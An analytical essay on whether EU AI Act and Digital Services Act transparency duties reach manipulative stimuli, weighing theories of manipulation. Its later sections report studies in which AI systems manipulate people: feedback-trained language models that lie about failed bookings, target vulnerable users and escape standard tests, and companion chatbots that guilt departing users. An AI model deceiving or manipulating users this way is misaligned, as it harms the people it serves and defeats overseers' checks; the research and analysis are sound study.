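# Whether transparency duties in the EU AI Act and Digital Services Act reach manipulative stimuli or only expose manipulative intent

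## What is the difference between exposing an intent and regulating a stimulus?

Online manipulation is the covert steering of people's choices through digital services, often by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. European Union law can address it in two broad ways. It can require companies to disclose facts, such as that a message is an advert or that a conversation partner is a machine, and it can forbid them to build or run a system in a certain way. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) each do some of both. The legal scholar Tegan Cohen argued in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that disclosure can expose an attempt at manipulation, but that much manipulative material stays outside its reach.

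The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and mainly binds providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. Deployers use one professionally. A provider outside the EU is also covered if people use the system's output in the EU. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for some systems, such as those where one company supplies both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. For example, providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Breaching Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Article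 5 contains the Act's outright bans, which cover certain manipulative techniques.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) binds online intermediaries, whether or not they use AI. Its provisions on manipulation mostly concern online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store what users supply and spread it to the public at their request. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have heavier duties once the Commission designates them. The Commission supervises these very large services, and a Digital Services Coordinator in each member state supervises the rest. Platforms must label adverts and outline how they target them and how they select content for feeds. Article 25 goes further and forbids platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that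 deceives or manipulates users.

### A label and an advert

Suppose a social network shows a 19-year-old an advert for a weight-loss supplement late in the evening, with a label in the corner that reads "This is an advert chosen for you." The reader learns from the label that somebody paid for the advert and somebody selected its audience, which may be useful to know. But the label does not change the picture, the wording, the hour or who is looking at the screen.

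A rule about the advert itself might instead bar the network from choosing when to show it based on the user's mood. The advert would then appear at another time, or not at all, whether or not the 19-year-old ever reads labels.

We need four terms to state this generally. A *stimulus* is anything a system puts before a person that can affect a choice, such as an advert, a message, a button layout, the order of a feed, or the timing of any of these. Calling something a stimulus does not imply wrongdoing. Cohen cites Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized the "nudge", for the point that no design is neutral. Every page has some layout and every feed has some order, so a law that prohibited stimuli as such would prohibit all interfaces.

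*Manipulative intent* is the aim of steering someone's choice by means that person is not meant to notice or weigh. Cohen follows the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, who separates the content of an appeal from the intention behind it, and illustrates the difference with tobacco. A government that puts gruesome warnings on cigarette packets makes a strong emotional appeal, but no smoker can mistake its purpose. When a tobacco company pays influencers to place its products in their posts, teenagers can see the products but cannot see that somebody put them there to get them smoking.

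A *transparency duty* is a legal duty to tell users, regulators, researchers or the public something about a system or its output. In the influencer case, a notice of payment reveals the missing fact, which is the purpose. Disclosure helps less where everyone already knows the purpose and the stimulus still works. A *design prohibition* is a legal ban on building or operating a system or interface in a given way, whatever the company discloses about it.

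A label is also a stimulus under the definition above, because a system puts it before a person, and it may change how the advert beside it works. Whether it does must be tested by experiment and cannot be settled by the definitions.

### Four test cases

Stimuli differ considerably in how much they depend on concealment, personal data and a deliberate plan. Four cases cover most of the range.

The first example is an advert timed to a moment of insecurity, which the platform detects by profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person. Cohen recounts that a Facebook Australia pitch document, leaked in 2017, promoted the company's ability to infer that young users felt stressed, anxious or useless, and to target them at insecure moments, such as when they were interested in "working out and losing weight". Facebook denied that it targeted anyone this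 way, so the document is better evidence of a capability than of a practice. Such insecurity is an individual vulnerability. It belongs to one person and may be brief, unlike the vulnerability that the law presumes of a whole group such as children.

The airline page needs no profiling, because it shows every visitor the same layout. Cohen takes the example from Harry Brignull, who documents dark patterns, interface designs that deceive users or steer them into choices they would not otherwise make. A budget airline's website preselects seats at an extra charge and puts the free option, skipping seat selection, in small print at the bottom of the page. All the text is visible, but the design works because people in the middle of a booking do not look everywhere. Cohen expects that machine learning could fit such pages to each visitor's lapses of attention. There is little intent left to expose,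 since travellers already know that airlines want to sell seats.

A social network may also tune its recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts in a feed, to maximise the time people spend there. The stimulus is the order and continuous supply of posts, none of which needs to be misleading or even commercial. In the DSA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the European Parliament and Council observed that very large services generally optimise their design to benefit business models that often run on advertising. They also listed interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions" among the risks. Intent is hard to identify here because engineers chose time spent as the target and the system ranks posts accordingly, without anyone deciding to keep a particular user awake late at night.

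The last case is a companion chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Companion chatbots are apps that offer friendship, romance or support through conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the reply used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?") and others to curiosity, by promising a selfie or one more thing to tell. In controlled chats with US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold.

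The audit's use of simulated users is a weakness, since real conversations with a companion run longer than four exchanges and get more personal. But real people also say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversation logs that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among the most engaged users. The stimulus here is a sentence and its timing, and a notice that the speaker is an AI changes neither.

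### From the first drafts to December 2026

Cohen's article dealt with the AI Act as the Commission had proposed it and described the DSA's advertising rules as still to come. Most of the relevant law has since taken effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The Commission proposes the DSA |
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 19 October 2022 | Parliament and Council adopt the DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 |
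| February 2023 | Cohen's article appears |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which enters into force on 1 August |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's prohibitions in Article 5 start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act's transparency duties in Article 50 start to apply |
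| 11 November 2026 | The Commission proposes the Digital Fairness Act |
| 2 December 2026 | The last grace period under Article 50 ends |

The amending regulation of July 2026 changes little for manipulation. According to the law firm Cobalt, it mainly postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. It leaves the start date of Article 50 unchanged, except that systems already on the market get four more months to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but these bans cover what a system depicts and don't address whether it steers people's choices.

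The Digital Fairness Act may matter more, but it is not yet law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on it. As proposed, it would extend a ban much like the one in the DSA's Article 25 to every trader with an online interface, including an airline selling its own seats.

### Three forms of the question

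Asking whether transparency duties "reach" a manipulative stimulus can mean three different things, and the answer for the same stimulus can differ depending on which is meant.

Whether a disclosure duty covers a stimulus depends on the wording of the law. The DSA requires a label on the insecurity advert because it is an advert on a platform. The airline's small print is not a platform advert, a deepfake or a machine that someone might mistake for a human, so the duties to label those things don't apply to it.

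Experiments are needed to show whether disclosure changes a stimulus's effect on the person who meets it. Someone who knows that a companion is software may still stay when it pleads. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger at the pressure, but not enjoyment, explained why people kept chatting after a manipulative farewell. People can apparently resent a message and still answer it. Because the experiments tested farewells rather than warnings, they only hint that an influence can continue after its target has noticed it.

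Disclosure may help someone other than the target to stop a manipulative stimulus. The DSA makes very large platforms keep a public archive of the adverts they show, and gives regulators and approved researchers a way to obtain the platforms' data. An official in Brussels might therefore read a disclosure that the 19-year-old never will. Cohen gives a reason to expect uneven results. Shoppers have grown wise to prices that end in 99 cents because everybody sees the same price tags and journalists write about them, but a stimulus tailored to one person or a small group seldom gets such scrutiny. On that reasoning, the airline page is easier to catch than the insecurity advert, because any passenger can take a screenshot that the next passenger will recognise, while the advert may have appeared in that form, at that moment, to only one person.

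Even a well-informed regulator needs a rule to apply. Disclosure can supply evidence for enforcing a design prohibition that covers the practice. Without such a prohibition, disclosure can lead at most to bad publicity, which a company may well decide to accept.

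## What is the argument, and do its premises hold together?

Cohen builds the case against relying on disclosure over three sections of the 2023 article, which define manipulation, criticise the bans in the draft AI Act and then assess transparency and consent. The article never sets the case out step by step, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Manipulation is hidden influence, and it usually works by exploiting a weakness in how the target makes decisions.
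2. What the manipulator has to hide is the intent to influence. The content of the appeal may be in plain view.
3. Telling people about adverts and deepfakes (images, audio or video that AI has faked or altered) will often reveal such an intent.
4. Much manipulative material is neither an advert nor a deepfake.
5. Most people cannot hold their own against a system that finds their particular weaknesses and tailors stimuli to them, even if they have information and can refuse consent.

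From these Cohen concludes that the law should not rest protection against manipulation on information and consent.

### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 comes from *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Playing on a weakness is not enough, because honest persuasion can do that too. Cohen's example is an app that helps people stop smoking. It may use peer pressure or emotional appeals, but its users know its purpose and want it to work. A manipulator denies people the chance to notice and think about the aim behind the influence. Cohen therefore objects to manipulation even when it benefits the target.

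For premise 2, Cohen borrows the distinction between content and intent from Bělohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019). Hiding the content always hides the intent. If a film flashes pictures of cancerous lungs for a millisecond, viewers do not see them, so they cannot tell that anyone wants them to give up smoking. But intent can also be hidden when the content is visible, as with the tobacco company's paid influencers. Cohen thinks the draft AI Act overlooked such cases because its ban on "subliminal" techniques covered only hidden content.

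Premise 5 depends on what machine learning adds to a very old practice. A salesman may know one customer well, or know from psychology how customers generally behave, but a machine-learning system can keep a detailed profile of each of millions of people and adjust its appeals to their responses. Cohen cites Facebook's account of how it delivers adverts, which says that its models predict how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, using that person's behaviour on and off Facebook, the advert's content and the time of day, among other things. Automated systems match adverts to people in under a second and can do so without a break.

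The Commission had assumed that most adults could look after themselves. Its draft ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protected only groups defined by age or disability. For everyone else, the memorandum that accompanied the draft pointed to data protection, consumer and digital services law, which it said would keep people properly informed and free to refuse profiling. Cohen goes through these laws and finds that they leave most of the work to the individual:

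- Notices about data collection come too early, since nobody can foresee what a company will later do with the data. Withholding data may not help either, because a system can infer a good deal about one person from what similar people have shared.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant automated decisions. EU data protection authorities have said that this can include adverts aimed at known vulnerabilities, such as high-interest loans offered to someone in financial trouble. But the right gives way once the person consents.
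- Consumer law asks what information the "average consumer" needs, although a manipulative system looks for the ways in which this consumer differs from the average.

Cohen grants that such mechanisms will help a small minority resist in some situations. The claim about everybody else is plausible, but Cohen supports it by describing what the systems can do, and cites no experiment in which people knew about an influence and still gave way to it. Of the five premises, this one most needs evidence from outside the article.

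### A sentence and its paraphrase

Premises 3 and 4 come from a single passage. Cohen writes that the new duties to explain adverts and mark deepfakes "would go some way toward exposing hidden influence attempts", but that adverts and deepfakes "do not cover the field when it comes to manipulative stimuli". *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (Yi and Li, 2024) summarised this as the view that the duties "might expose outright manipulative intent, but do not fully address manipulative stimuli".

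Yi and Li reviewed 65 studies, 50 from law and 15 from human-computer interaction, selected from 586 search results. They note that only a few of the papers examine the EU's newer digital laws for loopholes. The contrast between intent and stimuli is their one-sentence summary of Cohen's article rather than a finding of the review, so the review adds no evidence for it beyond what the article provides.

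The paraphrase also shifts the claim. Cohen contrasts the stimuli that the duties cover, adverts and deepfakes, with stimuli they don't cover, whereas Yi and Li contrast stimuli with intent. Their sentence can mean the same as Cohen's, and the word "fully" suggests that they wanted it to. But a reader could easily take it to mean that disclosure exposes the intent and leaves the stimulus unchanged, even where the law requires a label. "Outright" is also an odd word, since an outright intent hardly needs exposing and Cohen's point was that the duties can reveal a concealed one.

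The two readings call for different remedies. If the problem is that no transparency duty covers the airline's seat page, lawmakers can write one that does, but more such duties will not help if disclosure cannot change how a stimulus works.

Cohen's own examples complicate the matter because only one of the three, dark patterns, plainly falls outside a duty about adverts. The other two are "targeted ads served at moments of vulnerability" and embeds, which are images hidden inside larger ones. Cohen's example of an embed, a dollar bill in the lettuce of a KFC burger, comes from a television commercial. If that commercial were labelled, viewers would know that KFC wants to sell chicken but would still miss the dollar bill. Similarly, the insecurity advert can carry a label that doesn't disclose its timing.

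Premise 4 therefore mixes two shortcomings. The duties don't cover some stimuli, and some labels omit the feature that makes a stimulus manipulative. Neither shortcoming shows that a label disclosing that feature would fail, so Cohen has to rely on premise 5 for that claim.

Cohen analysed the 2020 proposal for the DSA, which would have required platforms to give "meaningful information about the main parameters" used to pick an advert's audience. Cohen expected the value of this duty to depend on what counted as meaningful, because the explanations platforms offered at the time revealed little about how their systems chose. The article does not address the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces. Premises 3 and 4 therefore need checking against the laws now in force. The other three premises are about manipulation and people, so amending the laws cannot change whether they are true.

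### If the intent is out in the open, is it still manipulation?

The main threat to the argument comes from its first two premises. Suppose the 19-year-old reads and understands a label on the supplement advert but buys the supplement anyway. If manipulation requires a hidden intent, and the label has revealed the intent, then nobody has manipulated this buyer. Disclosure would end manipulation by definition whenever it informed someone. Under premise 5, informed people still cannot resist, but what they fail to resist would no longer be manipulation.

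Susser and colleagues accept this consequence. They classify influences by how they affect the target's decision. Persuasion offers reasons or incentives and leaves the decision to the target. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, but the target still understands the situation and acts on that understanding. Manipulation interferes with the decision without the target noticing. Once people notice the influence, they can weigh it like any other consideration and again make the decision themselves.

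Susser and colleagues give the example of a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends parade martinis in front of the person, who gives in. In another, friends who know the person worries about gaining weight share articles about the calories in alcohol, without revealing why, and the person stays sober. Only the friends who shared the articles manipulated the person, although they did the person a favour. The friends with the martinis acted openly. Susser and colleagues conclude that the drinker either could not resist, and so was coerced, or could have resisted and acted on bad reasons.

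This seems too quick. The informed 19-year-old faces no threat, so "coercion" is a strange word for what happened. "Bad reasons" is closer, but it omits that someone else chose the moment when those reasons would have the most influence.

Sunstein objected that nobody could say how much about an influence must be revealed before it stops being hidden. For example, must a government explain the psychology that makes its cigarette warnings effective? Susser and colleagues answer that people need only a roughly correct idea of why the influence is there and how it works, and smokers have that. But if it emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would turn to drink, the influence would have been hidden all along, even though every word and picture on the packet was visible.

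For Susser and colleagues, influence can be manipulative even when its targets know the aim, if the method stays hidden. They imagine a manager who makes her sales team work late by pointing a convincing but fake gun at them. The staff know that she is trying to influence them and what she wants, but they are wrong about the means, and Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation. Cohen's second premise mentions only the intent, so it is narrower than the account it builds on.

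This helps with the timed advert. Susser and colleagues discuss the leaked Facebook document and judge the practice it described manipulative "beyond any doubt", if Facebook engaged in it. Their reason is that, although everyone knows advertisers want to sell things, few of the teenagers would know why they were seeing that particular advert at that moment.

Susser and colleagues reach a different verdict on Uber, which sent messages to drivers who tried to log off, telling them, for instance, that they were $10 short of earning $330. The messages play on people's fondness for reaching goals, but drivers can see what Uber is trying to do, and the messages do not target any driver's particular weakness. Susser and colleagues therefore call this pressure rather than manipulation. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver's bills were due, even if the wording were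 the same.

### Accounts on which open influence can manipulate

Many philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* suggests that nobody yet has a fully worked-out theory. Premise 1 therefore relies on one of several competing accounts of manipulation, and the choice of account affects what a label can do.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions*, published in 1996, collects cases of lying to people, tempting them, inciting them and playing on their emotions. In one story, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner agreed to pay attention only when Skinner stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle asks what such cases have in common, and what is wrong with the ones that involve no deception.

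Susser and colleagues report Noggle's view that a manipulator pushes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulation of this kind can happen openly, as in Noggle's example of Satan tempting the fasting Christ in the wilderness.

Noggle judges manipulation by the ideals that the manipulator accepts. On his account, an advertiser who stirs up a dread of being fat is manipulating people if the advertiser thinks the dread unfounded, whatever the label reveals, but not if the advertiser sincerely finds it appropriate. Anne Barnhill otherwise adopts the account but closes this loophole by asking what is objectively in the target's interest.

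Susser and colleagues reject the theory because people can make a worse decision without being manipulated, as with the martinis, or a better one because somebody manipulated them, as with the articles on calories. But Bělohrad defends Noggle's theory against a critic, and in a lecture the year before, *The Moral Status of Manipulation* (2018), he argued that manipulation essentially involves deception. Cohen thus takes the first two premises from authors who disagree about what manipulation is. They do agree that concealment matters, which is enough except in cases where the influence conceals nothing.

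In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view and offers a case very close to the timed advert. Zaire, an expert on behavioural targeting who works in online marketing, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She had planned not to have children, and she recognises the marketing for what it is and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk judges the adverts manipulative even though Zaire understands both their motive and their method.

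Not everyone will share that intuition, and Susser and colleagues could reply that the adverts merely gave Zaire a bad reason. Klenk therefore adds an argument that does not depend on examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesman's appeal to pride would be manipulation with one customer, but the same appeal would not be with a sharper or luckier one. Victims who could have seen through it would seem partly to blame. Governments would also be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining companies, because education is politically easier.

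Part of this criticism does not apply to Susser and colleagues. They agree that manipulation in the strict sense exists only where it succeeds, so they focus instead on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's technique can be one of these no matter who is listening.

The worry about governments is harder to dismiss. If manipulation ends once people are aware of it, a company or a legislator can always answer that people just need to be more aware. The Commission gave roughly that answer for adults outside the protected groups. Cohen rejects it but accepts the definition of manipulation that makes it possible.

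Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person manipulates someone by trying to make them do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them reasons for it. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. For example, a meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if its designers chose them to show users why a pause would be good for them, but they are if the designers would have used them even without showing this, because reminders keep people in the app.

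This definition is broad enough that parents count as manipulating their small children, and many sellers as manipulating their customers. Klenk accepts this result and adds that manipulation is not always wrong. Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, likewise denies that every case involves a wrong such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy. Even if they are right, a legislator who adopted either view would need a further test to decide which manipulation to forbid.

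### Two labels for the same advert

Suppose the platform showed the supplement advert late in the evening because it had inferred that the 19-year-old felt insecure. The advert might carry the short label from before, "This is an advert chosen for you," or a candid one, "You are seeing this now because you seem to be feeling insecure." The table covers the case where the 19-year-old reads and understands whichever label appears.

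| Account | With the short label | With the candid label |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent (Bělohrad's distinction as Cohen uses it) | Unclear: the aim of selling is open, but the aim of using the insecurity is not | No longer manipulative |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Still manipulative, because the reason for the timing stays hidden | No longer manipulative |
| Departure from ideals (Noggle) | Still manipulative if the advertiser means to stir up feelings or desires that it thinks unwarranted | The same |
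| Careless influence (Klenk) | Still manipulative if the platform chose the timing for sales, whether or not it revealed any reason to buy | The same |

The short label does not clearly end the manipulation on any of these accounts. The candid label does end it on the two accounts that require concealment, because it turns the advert into open pressure. It changes nothing on the other two, where manipulation depends on what the advertiser or platform was trying to do.

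The chatbot that pleads with departing users is harder to classify. A notice that the speaker is an AI removes one false belief, but users might still take "You're leaving already?" for the feelings of a character they have grown fond of, and never consider that the line keeps them in the app. Susser and colleagues do not count an open guilt trip as manipulation, so for them much depends on whether users realise the purpose of the guilt and whether anyone intended to hide that purpose.

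### A reply on Cohen's behalf

Cohen can keep the definition of manipulation as hidden influence and still deny that transparency duties end manipulation. Under that definition, manipulation ends when the person becomes aware of the influence, but a transparency duty only requires a company to supply information. The 19-year-old still has to notice the label, understand it and connect it with a passing mood, and the platform has picked the moment when that is least likely to happen.

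The label is visible but easy to miss, like the airline's free option. Cohen notes that what people perceive also varies with tiredness, hunger and surroundings. A system that can find lapses of attention and use them to sell seats can also find the moments when people don't read labels.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on how hidden influence is defined. *Online Manipulation* counts an influence as hidden if people are unaware of it, or if it thwarts their capacity to become aware. On that definition an unread label changes nothing, because the reader who skips it remains unaware. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), sets a stricter test. In a passage that Klenk quotes, it calls an influence covert if people are not aware of it and also "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying. Under that test a clear label might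 make an influence open even if nobody read it, and a company could defend itself by pointing to the label. Cohen relies on the looser definition in the law-review article, *Online Manipulation*, and the argument depends on it.

Cohen has another reason for the conclusion, and it holds whatever manipulation turns out to be. Resisting manipulation takes effort even when it works. People who have to inspect every advert and every page spend time that they could put to better use, and some will stop using digital services altogether. Cohen therefore rejects the view that individuals should have to overcome manipulative stimuli through information and constant vigilance. This claim about who should bear the burden belongs among the premises, because without it the argument would not cover the minority who can resist.

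Cohen's argument here is compatible with disclosure having some effect. When people adopt an app to change their habits, Cohen's own remedy would require the app to explain its techniques and ask for consent, which would be pointless if knowing about an influence made no difference. Cohen does not argue for the stronger reading of Yi and Li's sentence, on which disclosure leaves the stimulus just as powerful as before.

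The remaining case is a reader who understands the candid label, sees what the platform is doing and still buys the supplement because the advert appeals to a real insecurity. By Cohen's definition, nobody has manipulated this person. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens.

Cohen could switch to Klenk's account, but would then lose the simple reason for exempting the stop-smoking app. If its designers chose peer pressure merely because it works, the app would be manipulative however much its users knew. Cohen would give up less by conceding that the advert is not manipulative and objecting to it as exploitation. Susser and colleagues allow for this kind of objection in discussing Uber's practice of lining up the next ride before the current one ends. They find it too open to count as clearly manipulative, but add that there may be other reasons to question it. Cohen would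 still have to explain when it is wrong to exploit a weakness openly. The article does not explain this, and treats exploitation mainly as the way hidden influence works.

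## Can a stimulus manipulate when nobody intended it to?

Cohen's argument assumes that somebody intends to hide something, as the tobacco company does when it pays influencers. But many systems select what to show people by trial and error. Their developers specify an outcome, such as clicks, time spent or approval, and the software finds stimuli that produce it. If one of those stimuli works by exploiting a weakness, perhaps no person chose it, and then there is no plan for a label to expose.

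### How the loop works

Take the social network that tunes its feed for time spent, and suppose the 19-year-old opens it late in the evening. The system goes through four steps, over and over:

1. It observes. The system records what the user saw and what happened next, such as a click, a pause or another ten minutes of scrolling.
2. It predicts. A model trained on such records from many people estimates how this user would respond to each item available now.
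3. It selects. The system shows the item with the best predicted result, and now and then a less certain one to find out how it does.
4. It updates. The system compares the response with the prediction and adjusts, so that whatever worked becomes more likely next time, for this user and for similar ones.

In symbols, if *h* is the user's history and *r* the reward, the system looks for the stimulus *s* with the highest expected reward, E[*r* | *h*, *s*]. The expression doesn't represent why the person responded. Ten minutes spent on a useful video count the same as ten minutes spent on a dieting video by someone who feels inadequate. If people with a certain pattern of late scrolling stay longer for dieting videos, the system will tend to show them dieting videos. This can happen without a category called "insecure" and without any engineer noticing the connection.

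The prediction step now runs on a large scale. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts from a person's history whether they will like, share, save or dislike an item. Its developers started with 636 million recorded reactions from 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform and kept 435,000 samples, each with a history of 150 steps. Another system can then train on the predicted reactions instead of on people.

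### An adversary for human choices

The first work Cohen cites, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, describes a small laboratory version of this loop. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in a simple task. They then trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning: it learned by trial and error, earning a reward whenever the imitation behaved as the researchers wanted. They used the imitation because training on people would have taken too long, then tested the adversary on people recruited online.

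In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, yet the 157 participants picked the target 70% of the time. Simulations showed that the adversary assigned the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it, so people seldom saw those rewards.

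In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. Like the airline's seat page, the adversary worked without profiling. It controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about how any individual was doing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 participants averaged 11.7 errors, against 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

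The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could give some to the adversary, the researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. When the researchers rewarded the adversary for its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, sharply less later, and nothing in the last round. When they rewarded it for equal earnings, it repaid more and the gap between the players' earnings narrowed.

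These results are modest. The stakes were a few cents, and the 70% in the first task compares with a notional 50%, because no control group played with randomly placed rewards. But the results separate the goal from the method, which Cohen's word "intent" combines. The researchers meant to steer people towards one square, but they did not work out how to do it. They could hardly have written the tactic down beforehand, since it depended on regularities in human behaviour. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58% against the model of human players. Asking the researchers about their intentions would have revealed the goal but not the method.

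### Language models rewarded for approval

Later experiments used conversations instead of coloured shapes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small, safety-trained language model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

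| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool had failed | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a first risky act, such as smoking | The good mood of users who went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
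| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, although nobody had asked for them. But Williams and colleagues had set up the simulated users to reward such replies. Their experiment shows what this kind of feedback leads to. It doesn't measure how many real people give it.

They partly answered that worry by making the susceptible users rare. In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else sound advice. This is a simulated case of individual vulnerability, and the harm would barely show in an average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect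 it either. Williams and colleagues point out that a better check would use conversations like those in the training data, and only the developer has that data.

Their attempted remedy suggests that banning particular stimuli may only lead to different manipulative ones. They used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. But because the reward had not changed, the model learned to earn it by discouraging users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

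Asking the model about its aims would not have helped much. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answers.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded two small models for writing sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred, and told the models to stay truthful. In most comparisons, the trained models produced more misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric or encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The relative increases could be large, but the rates were often low. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% in one model's posts and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the other's.

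El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Success with a simulated audience can therefore carry over to humans. The result is weak evidence that deception makes a pitch more persuasive, because misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, and most of its advantage must have come from something else.

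### Trials with people

De Freitas and colleagues tested the companion apps' farewell tactics in randomised experiments. In one, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Those who received a friendly farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were promised "one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. In three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they meant to leave. Another experiment found that the promise worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the effect doesn't depend on a long attachment.

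The promise of one more thing also carried little risk for the company. When De Freitas and colleagues showed such exchanges to other people, participants rated the promise as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. Pleading ("I exist solely for you") and pretended physical restraint did put them off. If a company rewards its system for engagement and corrects it only when customers complain or cancel, the promise is the tactic the system is most likely to keep using.

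The largest of these trials, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Over nine studies, participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was told not to deceive. Others talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

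In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the model was told to manipulate. When it was given only the covert goal, 8.8% did. The researchers used a language model to count these replies, after checking it against human judgements. Nobody had requested the cues in the 8.8%, but the researchers had supplied the covert goal. People had therefore set the aim and left the method to the system, much as in the experiment with the squares.

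More cues did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy studies, both models changed opinions more than the cards did, and the model instructed to manipulate had no clear advantage over the other. In the investment studies, both models persuaded more people than the cards did to change sides and to stake part of a bonus, although the manipulative model was better at strengthening views people already held. In the supplement studies, the model without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. Cards can't hold a conversation, so comparing the models with them does not separate the effect of manipulation from the ordinary effect of arguing with a fluent partner. Akbulut and colleagues also note that earlier trials had mixed results on how much tailoring a message to a person adds, which matters for Cohen's claim that tailored stimuli are especially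 hard to resist.

### Designed, learned or tolerated

A manipulative stimulus is *designed* if a person chose it or wrote an instruction that calls for it. It is *learned* if training or optimisation produced it without such a choice. Either kind becomes *tolerated* once the company knows about it and leaves it in place. The airline's seat page is designed. A feed that drifts towards dieting videos at night is probably learned, at least at first.

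Nobody outside the companies can say which of these words fits the companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues write that the farewells could come from optimisation, from developers' prompts or from fine-tuning, and that the designers may not know how common they are. The apps differed a great deal:

- PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells and Talkie to 57%.
- Replika did so in 31% of cases, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%.
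- Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

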